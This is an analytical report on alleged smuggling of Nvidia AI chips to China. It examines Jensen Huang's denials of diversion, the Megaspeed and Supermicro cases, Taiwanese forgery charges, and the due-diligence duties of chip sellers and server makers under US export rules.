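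When a company says it found no smuggling, the reassurance this offers depends on how likely its checks were to detect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official is 80% sure that large-scale smuggling is happening, or odds of 4 to 1. If the company's checks would detect such smuggling 25% of the time, finding nothing lowers the odds to 3 to 1, and the official should still be 75% sure. If the company could trace its chips and would detect it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the odds to 1 to 5, and the official should be only about 17% sure. Nvidia in 2025 was much nearer the first case, and it was arguing against proposals to build location checks into its chips.

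Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, five months before Huang told Bloomberg that there was no diversion. According to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Nvidia did so after inspections in which, Huang later testified, Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". A customer who hides boxes is a red flag in BIS's sense, though it is not proof that the missing boxes went to China.

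### The senators' letters and the hearing Huang missed

Banks and Warren sent their letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 23 March 2026, the week the Justice Department announced the Supermicro charges. They asked him to pause all active licences to export Nvidia's advanced chips to China or to intermediaries in Southeast Asia until BIS had checked the buyers in person. They also asked him to determine whether Nvidia's leaders had made materially false or misleading statements about diversion, and whether those statements had influenced licensing. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) noted that Huang had made the remarks while Nvidia was trying to secure licences for China.

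The senators also wrote that if Nvidia could not tell that customers in Southeast Asia were sending chips on to China, it could hardly ensure that a buyer inside China would keep to the terms of a licence. That seems right for any diversion after delivery, which would be as hard for Nvidia to detect in Shenzhen as in Kuala Lumpur. The letter had no visible effect on the licences. BIS's records from seven weeks later list more than 879,000 approved chips.

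On 1 June Warren then wrote to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and the chair of the board's audit committee, asking what records the committee had received in support of the "no evidence" claim. This was a good question because it did not depend on what Huang privately thought. If anyone at Nvidia had looked into diversion before he denied it, there would be a file.

Warren also invited Huang to testify at a public hearing on AI on 11 June. He declined the next day. His reply (Huang, 2026) discussed American leadership and supercomputers and offered to host senators at Nvidia's headquarters, but did not mention export controls. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, Warren complained that he had still found time for the dinner. Declining was lawful, and company heads often do it, but it meant that for another six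 months nobody could ask him under oath what he had based the denials on.

### Whether a smuggled data centre is a dead end

On 24 June Huang told shareholders that building AI infrastructure with diverted chips would fail because smugglers could not get Nvidia's support or repairs (Stan 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*). Nvidia had made the same argument to the Financial Times a year earlier. It is the truest of the three claims, because large groups of AI chips do break down often. Meta reported that when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

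But the same figures suggest that an owner could cope without Nvidia's help. About 220 of Meta's interruptions came from a faulty GPU or its memory. If every such fault had ruined a chip, which is surely too pessimistic, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. A Chinese company could cover a year of losses at that rate by buying one spare for every ten chips. Black-market buyers already pay up to twice the maker's price, so having to buy 10% more chips is unlikely to deter them.

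Owners of banned chips may not need many spares, because they can get chips repaired. In July 2025 Reuters found about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen that repaired banned Nvidia chips, one of which said it handled up to 500 a month. A repair trade of that size implies that many of these chips are in use and that their owners think them worth repairing. Huang's argument is stronger for the newest systems, in which 72 chips work as one liquid-cooled machine and a single fault can stop a whole rack. Fewer people outside Nvidia and its partners know how to fix these systems.

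Refusing service is still a sensible policy, because it makes smuggled chips worth somewhat less and costs Nvidia little. The drawback for enforcement is that an owner who knows Nvidia will refuse to help never sends in a serial number, so Nvidia loses one of its few ways of learning where a chip went.

The "dead end" argument also helped Nvidia publicly because the company could make it without conceding that smuggling was happening, and could keep making it after prosecutors had made "no evidence" impossible to defend. By June 2026 Huang knew there was evidence of diversion. He later confirmed under oath that he had been personally aware of it by early that year, according to The Straits Times' *Lawyers suing Nvidia seize ‘gold mine’ in Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

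### The admission

Huang lost his post for 11 days in November 2026, after news broke of his affair with a former Megaspeed executive. He was back in charge of Nvidia by 1 December, when two House committees interviewed him under oath for more than 11 hours. He began with a prepared statement that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. Under questioning, he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that the committees asked him repeatedly whether he stood by his 2025 remark, and that he would not answer. He referred them to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures and said Teter was responsible for export compliance.

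In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the Republican chairmen accused Huang of "willful blindness" and counted 138 uses of "I do not recall". They probably meant "willful blindness" loosely, but it is close to the "willful avoidance" of facts in BIS's definition of knowledge.

Two days later Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, which had invited him in June. Its chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Huang answered, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026), a transcript from the newsletter Decoding Fox News. He blamed a complicated supply chain of computer makers, data centres and cloud providers, with "sources of leakages". In his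 written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and mentioned new compliance posts and a tracking system, Fleet Intelligence.

This accurately describes the supply chain, as it did in May 2025, when Huang told Bloomberg that the same customers could be relied on to monitor themselves.

### Belief as a defence

Warren accused Huang of lying in his earlier statements. "It was not a lie," Huang said, adding that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. That explanation addressed only one customer, although Warren's accusation was about his denials in general.

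Nobody has published evidence that Huang knew of diversion in May or November 2025, so his denials may have been mistaken rather than dishonest. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, seemed to accept part of this. Huang now agrees that some chips reached China, "which was not the case when he made prior statements", Meeks said in the committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Meeks also wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns.

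The defence is weaker for Nvidia than for Huang himself. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, Gioino reports, so somebody at the company knew in the month of Huang's first denial that the government was asking about a large customer. Huang was speaking for Nvidia when he told the press "There's no evidence", and he stated it as fact, so listeners would take it to mean that the company had checked.

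In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share-offering documents, the US Supreme Court held that a company may be liable for an opinion it sincerely holds if it misleads investors by leaving out important facts about what it knew or how it had looked into the matter. If nobody at Nvidia had investigated before Huang spoke, that would be such a fact. The plaintiffs in the current suits would still have to show that he misled them knowingly or recklessly.

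Warren says that Huang lied to the public and his investors, and "perhaps" to government regulators. Her hesitation over regulators is reasonable, because the government knew more than the public or investors did. By the time BIS was licensing H200s, the Justice Department had made its arrests and Commerce had been asking about Megaspeed for months, so officials who relied on Huang's word did so by choice. Warren's better complaint about licensing is that Nvidia may not have accurately represented, in its applications, the risk that the Chinese military would get its chips. According to Mollman, Huang replied that the company had argued that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. A false statement in an application is more serious than one to a reporter, because officials are supposed to be able to rely on it.

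Senators Banks and Warren argue that Huang's denials were inexcusable because newspapers had already reported the smuggling. But the more widely known the smuggling was, the harder it is to show that the denials deceived anyone, and companies facing securities suits regularly argue that investors already had the truth from other sources. The likely reply is that investors had to weigh newspaper stories citing unnamed brokers against a flat denial from the chief executive, and had good reason to think he knew more.

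### What the denials protected and what they cost

Nvidia's denials mattered most immediately for its export licences. When Huang spoke in Taipei, the company had just lost its H20 sales in China. As the March letter shows, an official who thinks chips are leaking through Malaysia will be slower to approve direct sales to China. The denials also helped Nvidia's case against the wider rules. The main argument for the diffusion rule was that buyers in third countries were passing chips on to China, so if there was no diversion, there was little reason to limit sales to those countries. Warren says Huang also lobbied successfully to keep new chip restrictions out of the 2025 defence bill.

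Investors had a different worry, that some of Nvidia's revenue might depend on smuggling. Huang said in April 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero". Two weeks later Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, alleged that China still accounted for more than 20% of the company's computing revenue, partly through diversion. Its figure is far from established. But if a fifth of that revenue did depend on smugglers and intermediaries, better enforcement would put it at risk, and shareholders would want to know. Senator Ruben Gallego accused Huang of selling out the country "just to keep that stock market high".

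Denying the smuggling may also have helped Nvidia legally. A company that says publicly that its chips are reaching China through resellers has more or less admitted to "an awareness of a high probability" that some of its sales will end that way. It would then have to treat many ordinary orders as suspicious. Nvidia's lawyers had reason to avoid such an admission, though silence would have avoided it as well as a denial did.

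At least four investor lawsuits are pending in San Francisco, and lawyers expect many more, The Straits Times reports. On 4 December Nvidia said it would delay its quarterly report while the board investigates whether Huang's conduct led to violations of US law. Its shares lost as much as $2tn in value after the affair became public, then began to recover. It is unclear how much of the loss was due to the denials. Michael Klausner, who studies securities suits at Stanford, sees the fall after Huang's resignation as a problem for the plaintiffs, presumably because Nvidia can say that investors were reacting to the loss of its chief executive.

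Reed Kathrein, a plaintiffs' lawyer, told the newspaper that the case could produce one of the largest settlements in the history of securities fraud, though he has an interest in saying so. The largest so far, over the energy company Enron, came to about $7.2bn. That is less than Nvidia now takes in as revenue in six days, and less than the roughly $8bn of H20 sales it expected to lose in one quarter of 2025.

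Nvidia's denials also lasted a long time on weak evidence. Prosecutors contradicted them in November 2025, December 2025 and March 2026, but BIS kept approving chips. Congress began to press Huang seriously only after the affair, when Republicans joined in. Republican pressure may now achieve what the letters did not. Scott told Huang that several senators have export-control bills that belong in this year's defence act, and that he hoped Huang would support them as fully as he had just promised to help.

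## Megaspeed: a large customer under suspicion

Megaspeed International, the customer Huang vouched for in the Senate, is a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. Prosecutors have not charged it with a crime, and it denies wrongdoing. But the company accounts for about two-fifths of Epoch AI's tally of alleged diversions, and its case shows in unusual detail what Nvidia did after it came to doubt a big buyer.

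### What the $13.3bn consists of

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese games company. Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen who is not related to Jensen Huang, ran it until August 2025.

Megaspeed spent less on chips than the $13.3bn in deals that news reports attribute to it. Reuters reached that figure by adding up 110 entries in the company's internal records for 2024 and 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, the entries include deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Two of the largest are refundable deposits, together worth $3.6bn, from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Malaysian data-centre space, some of it only proposed, accounts for another $1.9bn, and deals between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries for more than $300m. At least two-fifths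 of the total is therefore not for hardware.

Trade records are a better guide to what Megaspeed bought. They show at least $4.8bn of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), which summarises reporting by larger outlets. The biggest hardware orders in the internal records total about $2.5bn and cover some 6,500 servers with H100s or H200s and 249 "modules" of the GB300, a Blackwell system. That would be about 70,000 chips at the usual eight per server, if the $3.2m price of a module means it is a full rack of 72. Reuters could not establish which orders the suppliers had filled, who used the machines, or whether anyone had obtained the export licences that some deals may have needed.

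The Apex deposits were about $3.45m for each Blackwell system, slightly more than the $3.2m that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary agreed to pay for each GB300 module. If the machines were similar, Apex was advancing the whole price of the hardware. Because its parent, Alibaba, is Chinese, Apex needed a US licence to buy such chips, but it could generally rent them without one until November 2026. A cloud company that buys servers with a Chinese customer's money and rents them to that customer may have broken no rule, but the customer gets nearly everything the licence requirement was meant to deny it. Alibaba says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026).

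### The boxes

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing "suspicious activity". Singapore opened an inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations in server purchases. In May 2025 US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Greenwood and Cameron, in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, attribute these dates to the US and Singapore governments, so they are among the firmest facts in the case.

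Nvidia's inspectors had meanwhile visited Megaspeed's data centres. Mollman reports that Huang testified they got the impression Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes, "for whatever reason". Huang told another senator that Megaspeed's ownership had not been the problem.

Nobody has said what was in the boxes. They may have held servers waiting for installation, something commercially sensitive, or nothing. But an unexplained red flag was reason enough for Nvidia to refuse further sales. It gave up a customer worth billions within about a month of the government's request, although in a shortage it could presumably sell the same chips to someone else.

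The refusal did not stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia hardware. Bloomberg found that it imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, as reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The internal records include an $804m order for the 249 GB300 modules, dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling. The two sums are close, so they may cover the same machines. The supplier was Aivres Systems, a California company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States has blacklisted.

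Nvidia's list applies to its own sales. It keeps a customer from buying chips through server makers only if Nvidia tells those companies and is willing to stop supplying them too. It is unclear whether Nvidia warned Aivres.

### What Nvidia said afterwards

In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Commerce was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls. The newspaper put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia products at about $2bn. Nvidia said its own inquiry had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. It said its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites again that week and seen a small commercial cloud. Nvidia had stopped selling to that cloud four months earlier.

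Six weeks later Huang flatly denied any diversion for a second time. Then, on 23 December 2025, Megaspeed answered a critical Bloomberg report by pointing to six months of on-site inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia, which it said had confirmed "no evidence" of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Megaspeed was citing Nvidia's visits in its defence, although they had led Nvidia to stop doing business with it. The cut-off seems to have become public only in November 2026, so readers in 2025 could not have seen the contradiction.

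Jensen Huang was more specific on 29 October 2026, after the Times reported that the US government was investigating Alice Huang as a possible Chinese agent. "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," he said, according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). In early November Nvidia still said it had "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the diversion claims the year before.

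The statement about counting and the testimony about boxes could both be true. Inspectors can count every chip a customer has deployed without seeing what is in storage, and chips in storage are the easiest to ship away. A later visit may instead have cleared up the question about the boxes, though then it is odd that Nvidia doesn't appear to have resumed sales. In the Senate, Warren said that Huang must have counted "with his eyes closed", because the chips were reportedly turning up in a data-centre project in Shanghai.

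The October 2025 reply is harder to defend. A customer who seems to be hiding boxes gives a seller some reason to suspect diversion, and Nvidia thought that was enough to stop selling. An accurate reply would have been that Nvidia had found no proof, still had unanswered questions and had suspended sales. That would also have warned every server maker, bank and data-centre landlord dealing with Megaspeed.

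### The inquiry at Commerce

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in 2025. Within weeks, Commerce investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler and, in a separate order, not to name Megaspeed in outside communications, YAC News reports. In August, Teter emailed the agents on the case to say that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them. The Justice Department later asked BIS to pause its work and took over the investigation.

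The department has not said who gave the instruction about Nvidia or whether it slowed the case. Kessler did not answer reporters' questions. An unnamed Commerce official said he had told the agents to handle the matter by the book and had not directed them to share information with Nvidia. A BIS spokesman said enforcement was at an all-time high. Nvidia says Teter called to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments.

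The order of events alone does not show that the call led to the instruction. Agencies sometimes route contact with a large company through one office, and prosecutors often ask regulators to stand aside so that two sets of interviews don't damage a criminal case. But Kessler was an awkward choice because he also ran licensing. In the summer of 2025 Nvidia was pressing the administration for permission to sell the H20, and Kessler, who would handle those licences, now controlled investigators' access to the company.

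Former officials describe a wider problem. Dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China came almost to a halt in 2025, and investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI, according to a CBS News report quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. CBS does not name its sources, and people who left an agency on bad terms may exaggerate. Even if enforcement was at a record high, as claimed, chip-smuggling cases could have stalled while the total rose. The smuggling arrests of late 2025 are also consistent with the former officials' account, since the Justice Department announced them, as one would expect if investigators had taken their cases outside Commerce.

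Lutnick is due to answer questions in public on 17 December. CBS News reports that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

### What is charged, alleged and unknown

On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, five related companies and Apex on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Anyone who wants to send them goods covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which BIS will refuse by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. The listing adds little to what outsiders know about where the chips went, because BIS needs much less evidence for a listing than a prosecutor needs for a conviction.

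The Justice Department's criminal investigation continues. Nvidia is not its focus but has received a subpoena, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said prosecutors found no evidence of a crime by the company or its chief executive, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026). The FBI is separately investigating whether Alice Huang broke foreign agent laws. China's embassy calls the allegations about her groundless smears, and Singapore's government says its own inquiry had nothing to do with espionage. Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers to investigate and says verifiable evidence does not support the reports about it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026).

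Two years after the US investigation began, the public still does not know whether Megaspeed sent any restricted chips to China. The internal records do not show any hardware arriving there.

### Eleven days in November

Jensen Huang had a personal relationship with Alice Huang that he did not disclose to Nvidia's board. He testified that they met at the end of 2023, at a dinner Nvidia held in Southeast Asia for new cloud customers, and that the affair lasted from late 2024 to late 2025 or early 2026. He denies giving her confidential information. He says he never suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence and first learned of such suspicions from the Times.

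The affair was a problem for Nvidia's due diligence because it gave the person at the top a private interest in one customer's good name. It lasted through the government's request for records, the inspections and the cut-off. Companies normally ask an executive in that position to step back from decisions about the customer, but Nvidia could not because its board did not know. Forlini (2026), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*, notes that the relationship continued after the cut-off.

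Nobody has shown that he protected Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to it during the affair, which suggests either that he stayed out of the decision or that the compliance staff prevailed. The conflict may have had subtler effects. Alice Huang had appeared with him in photographs on social media, and an inspector who had seen them might hesitate to demand that her staff open a box. The conflict also undermines his assurances about Megaspeed. He was the main witness for Nvidia's diligence on the company when he said in October 2026 that his dealings with her had been "completely normal", which was untrue.

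Nvidia opened an investigation on 8 November, after Huang acknowledged the affair to the company. He resigned a few days later, and Kress took over. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, the day BIS blacklisted Megaspeed. He told the Senate that Trump had called him twice while he was out, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The calls came while one department was leading a criminal investigation of his former customer and another was preparing to blacklist it. Such assurances would have given the board reason to think that the government's anger over smuggling had limits.

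### What an inspection can tell a seller

Inspectors walking through a data centre can't tell which machines are missing without a list of what the customer bought.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer has bought 5,000 servers and sent 500 to China. A visitor without a list sees 4,500 servers running and reports that nothing is wrong. A visitor with all 5,000 serial numbers can ask to see 30 servers chosen at random. The chance that all 30 are still on site is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%, so this check would take an afternoon and expose the scheme about 96% of the time.

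The customer's best defence against the second visitor is to say that the missing server is in another warehouse or still in its box. An inspector therefore most needs to see inside any box the customer won't open, and a visit that ends without opening it is a weak test. Nvidia would also have had trouble drawing up a complete list for Megaspeed, which bought much of its equipment from server makers such as Aivres, because it would have had to collect serial numbers from each of them.

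Even a perfect count of a customer's chips would not establish who owns the customer or who uses the chips. Senator Ruben Gallego told Jensen Huang that a holding company of Alice Huang's had owned Megaspeed in 2023. Jensen Huang replied that he had never heard of it and recalled a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner. Company registers recorded the ownership, and Megaspeed's contracts and accounts recorded the billions in deposits from Alibaba's unit. A seller could have asked for these records without visiting a data centre.

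### The cost of finding out

By June 2025 Nvidia could keep selling to Megaspeed, stop, or require that the boxes be opened before it sold more. Stopping dealt with the legal risk of new orders. Opening the boxes would not have reduced that risk further, and Nvidia might have learned things it was better off not knowing.

Proof of smuggling would have threatened Nvidia's future business more than its past sales. The rules mostly judge a seller by what it knew when it sold, so discovering later that chips were missing would not have made an innocent sale illegal. But export regulations forbid a company to service or otherwise deal in goods it knows were exported illegally, so Nvidia would have had to work out which chips it could no longer support. Proof against Megaspeed would also have cast doubt on other young cloud companies, and Huang recalled that almost all the executives at the 2023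 dinner came from young companies. Nvidia would also have had to drop its public denials just as it was asking for licences to sell in China.

A seller in that position does best to stop selling once it becomes suspicious, as Nvidia did. That response is lawful and better than continuing to sell. But nobody traces the chips already delivered, and other suppliers keep selling to the same buyer because they don't know what the first one saw. Since 2023, BIS has offered to count a tip about somebody else's violation in a company's favour if the company later faces a penalty itself, but that is a small reward for a company that doesn't expect a penalty.

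The duty to perform "robust due diligence" in BIS's November rule helps because it applies before a seller knows of any wrongdoing. Banks have a stronger duty. An American bank that suspects a customer of laundering money must report the suspicion to the Treasury, even without proof, and the law protects it from being sued for the report. Under the same duty, a chip seller would have had to tell BIS about the boxes in June 2025, and reporting would have been safer for it than keeping quiet. Banks respond by reporting almost everything, filing millions of reports a year, and investigators read few of them closely. Chip companies have far fewer large customers, so they would file fewer reports.

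Former officials say the Commerce Department had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, at least six months before Nvidia's inspectors noticed the boxes. If they are right, a report would have done little in this case.

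## Supermicro and the other server makers

After Nvidia cut off Megaspeed, Megaspeed could still turn to server makers for Nvidia hardware. The largest chip-smuggling case US prosecutors have brought concerns one of those server makers, Supermicro, where two of the three people charged worked.

### The New York case

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and ran its business development. Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment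 calls Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro as if for the company's own use. It says Supermicro shipped the servers through Taiwan to Company-1, and a shipping firm repacked them for buyers in China.

Headlines usually put the scheme at $2.5bn, which is what Company-1 spent on Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510m worth reached China, but that figure covers only about three weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025. Company-1's purchases averaged about $24m a week over the two years, so it was buying around seven times as fast in those weeks. Prosecutors do not explain the rush, but it may be because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May.

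As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds and to get a "friendly" auditor. Prosecutors say the defendants then showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China, first when Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025 and again when the Commerce Department inspected in December. Supermicro's team recorded 2,107 servers at the August audit, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If the allegation is right, even a careful count against a list of serial numbers would have done little to expose the replicas unless somebody also switched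 some of the machines on.

Compliance staff had stopped the sham Thai order in 2023, but in that case the people pushing for the sale were strangers. At Supermicro, those pushing for sales allegedly included a founder and director, whom a compliance officer would find much harder to refuse.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. His plea agreement requires him to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask, EconoTimes reports. The plea is the best evidence so far that the scheme existed, because Sun admitted his part in court, but it does not prove what Liaw did, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang has not appeared in court, and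 prosecutors say he is living in Taiwan.

### Supermicro's response

A week after the arrests, Supermicro's chief executive told investors in *A Letter From CEO Charles Liang* (2026) that the company appeared to have been "a victim of the elaborate schemes" of the three men. Supermicro put the two men it employed on leave and immediately dropped the third, Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the day after his arrest. In April the company announced an inquiry led by two independent directors, with an outside law firm and forensic accountants.

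The inquiry reported in August and, according to Supermicro, found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" knew of the alleged scheme. That wording excludes Liaw, who was a senior vice president throughout the period but no longer held the post. Supermicro also fired employees in sales, technical support and business development, The Circuit reported, so the inquiry evidently found misconduct by people other than the men prosecutors had charged.

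Even if the finding about senior managers is true, they may still bear some responsibility. Supermicro's sales in the quarter to June 2025 were about $5.8bn, and the $510m of servers made up almost 9% of that. Senior managers could have noticed one customer in Southeast Asia buying on that scale without knowing of any smuggling.

Supermicro had investigated itself before. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned in 2024, saying it could no longer rely on management, and a special committee of one new director then looked into several matters, including exports. *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (Gerut, 2026) reports that she reviewed 11 export transactions and saw no sign that anyone had tried to evade the rules. The review largely concerned shipments that might have gone to Russia, according to the National Law Review, and it found weak documentation, tracking and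 training. Prosecutors say the diversion to China had already begun by then.

The committee also looked at Supermicro's rehiring of people who had left in 2018 after a board inquiry. The inquiry was connected to an accounting investigation that cost the company $17.5m. Liaw, who had retired in February 2018, came back as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, shortly before the alleged scheme started. Gerut does not accuse him of wrongdoing in the earlier affair.

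Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. US law would allow them to, since a company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. The U.S. Attorney said the defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues", and the revenue went to Supermicro. The company's obvious defense is that the defendants deceived its compliance staff. According to lawyers writing for Mondaq, export cases more often end with a corporate settlement and an outside monitor, and no charges against executives.

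Supermicro still faces legal risk. Because Liaw was on the board, BIS could treat what he knew as Supermicro's knowledge and seek a civil penalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission sent Supermicro a second subpoena in April 2026. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that a grand jury has also subpoenaed the company, though the article is from a small news site.

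### The Taiwanese case

Selling restricted chips to China is not strictly a crime in Taiwan, but falsifying the paperwork is, so prosecutors in the port city of Keelung built their case on forgery. In May 2026 they executed search warrants against three people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* reports that in June they raided Supermicro's Taiwan offices, six homes and three company sites. The inquiry extended to employees of Albatron Technology, which distributes Supermicro's servers, and of Chief Telecom, which runs data centres. On 24 July the authorities searched the home and workplace of an Nvidia employee surnamed Chang (not Steven Chang of Supermicro) and detained him.

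Prosecutors indicted nine people on 24 August for forgery and breach of trust. They did not name the defendants, but Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica and Reuters, reports that the nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees. The defendants allegedly forged documents to make it look as if 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, a Blackwell model, were installed and running at a site in Taiwan. Of these, 74 reached customers in China, and customs officers stopped the other 56 after noticing irregularities.

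Assuming the usual eight chips per server, about 600 chips got through, a tiny number compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000. The case matters more because of who was involved, if the allegations are true. Nvidia tells critics that it relies on its partners to keep sales lawful, but people at the chip designer, the server maker, the distributor and the data centre allegedly all helped make a false record look genuine, and a customs officer caught it.

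Neither Nvidia nor Supermicro is under investigation in Taiwan. Breach of trust is an offence against the person or company whose affairs the accused was handling, so the charge fits the two companies' view of themselves as victims. Prosecutors listed higher "corporate compliance costs" among the harms. Supermicro said it was working closely with the Taiwanese authorities. In response to the July detention, Nvidia called smuggling "a nonstarter" and said even small shipments went through thorough review. Taiwan's government says it is considering a criminal ban on all AI chip exports to China.

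### Lenovo, HPE and Dell

Other server makers appear in the court records as sellers whom smugglers lied to. In Operation Gatekeeper, the $160m case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, the supplier was Lenovo, which has headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court documents. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, used a Houston shell company to order more than 7,000 H100s and H200s. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the first batch, 60 boards carrying up to eight chips each, was for a user in the United States, but it went to a company in Shenzhen. He said the second order, worth $55.6m, was for an AI company in Thailand.

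BIS agents stopped part of the second order at Atlanta in February 2025, but shipments from Lenovo kept reaching warehouses near New York, where workers relabelled them for export under an invented brand name. It is unclear whether BIS had told Lenovo about the seizure. Investigators building a criminal case often keep quiet, which means the seller carries on selling.

In May 2025 somebody told investigators about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and BIS quietly removed the chips. The buyers, thinking thieves had taken them, paid a $1m ransom to an undercover agent.

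Lenovo called this "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part. But it was unusual for a Houston shell company to want $160m of chips, first for an American user and then for a Thai one. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who studies chip smuggling, told the magazine that the question for Lenovo was whether it should have done better due diligence. If a server builder fails at that, he said, Nvidia "really isn't to blame".

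Senators Banks and Warren disagree with him on the last point. They told Commerce in their March letter, posted by the Senate Banking Committee, that Nvidia's due-diligence duties "cannot be waived or outsourced". Grunewald is probably right about the law when the server maker is the exporter and Nvidia has seen no red flags, but the senators have a point in practice, because Nvidia picks the server makers and can set their terms.

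Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) equipment is involved in a Florida case, one of the cases the Justice Department announced on the day of Jensen Huang's second denial. Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li used a sham estate agency in Tampa as the buyer. They say that 400 A100s reached China and that agents stopped two further attempts, one of them involving ten HPE supercomputers with H100s, as Gerut reported. According to EconoTimes, the agency, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal. An estate agency ordering supercomputers is the kind of mismatch between buyer and product that BIS's guidance illustrates with a bakery. It is unclear whether HPE or a reseller took the order. Prosecutors have not accused HPE of anything, and Gerut's article includes no reply from the company.

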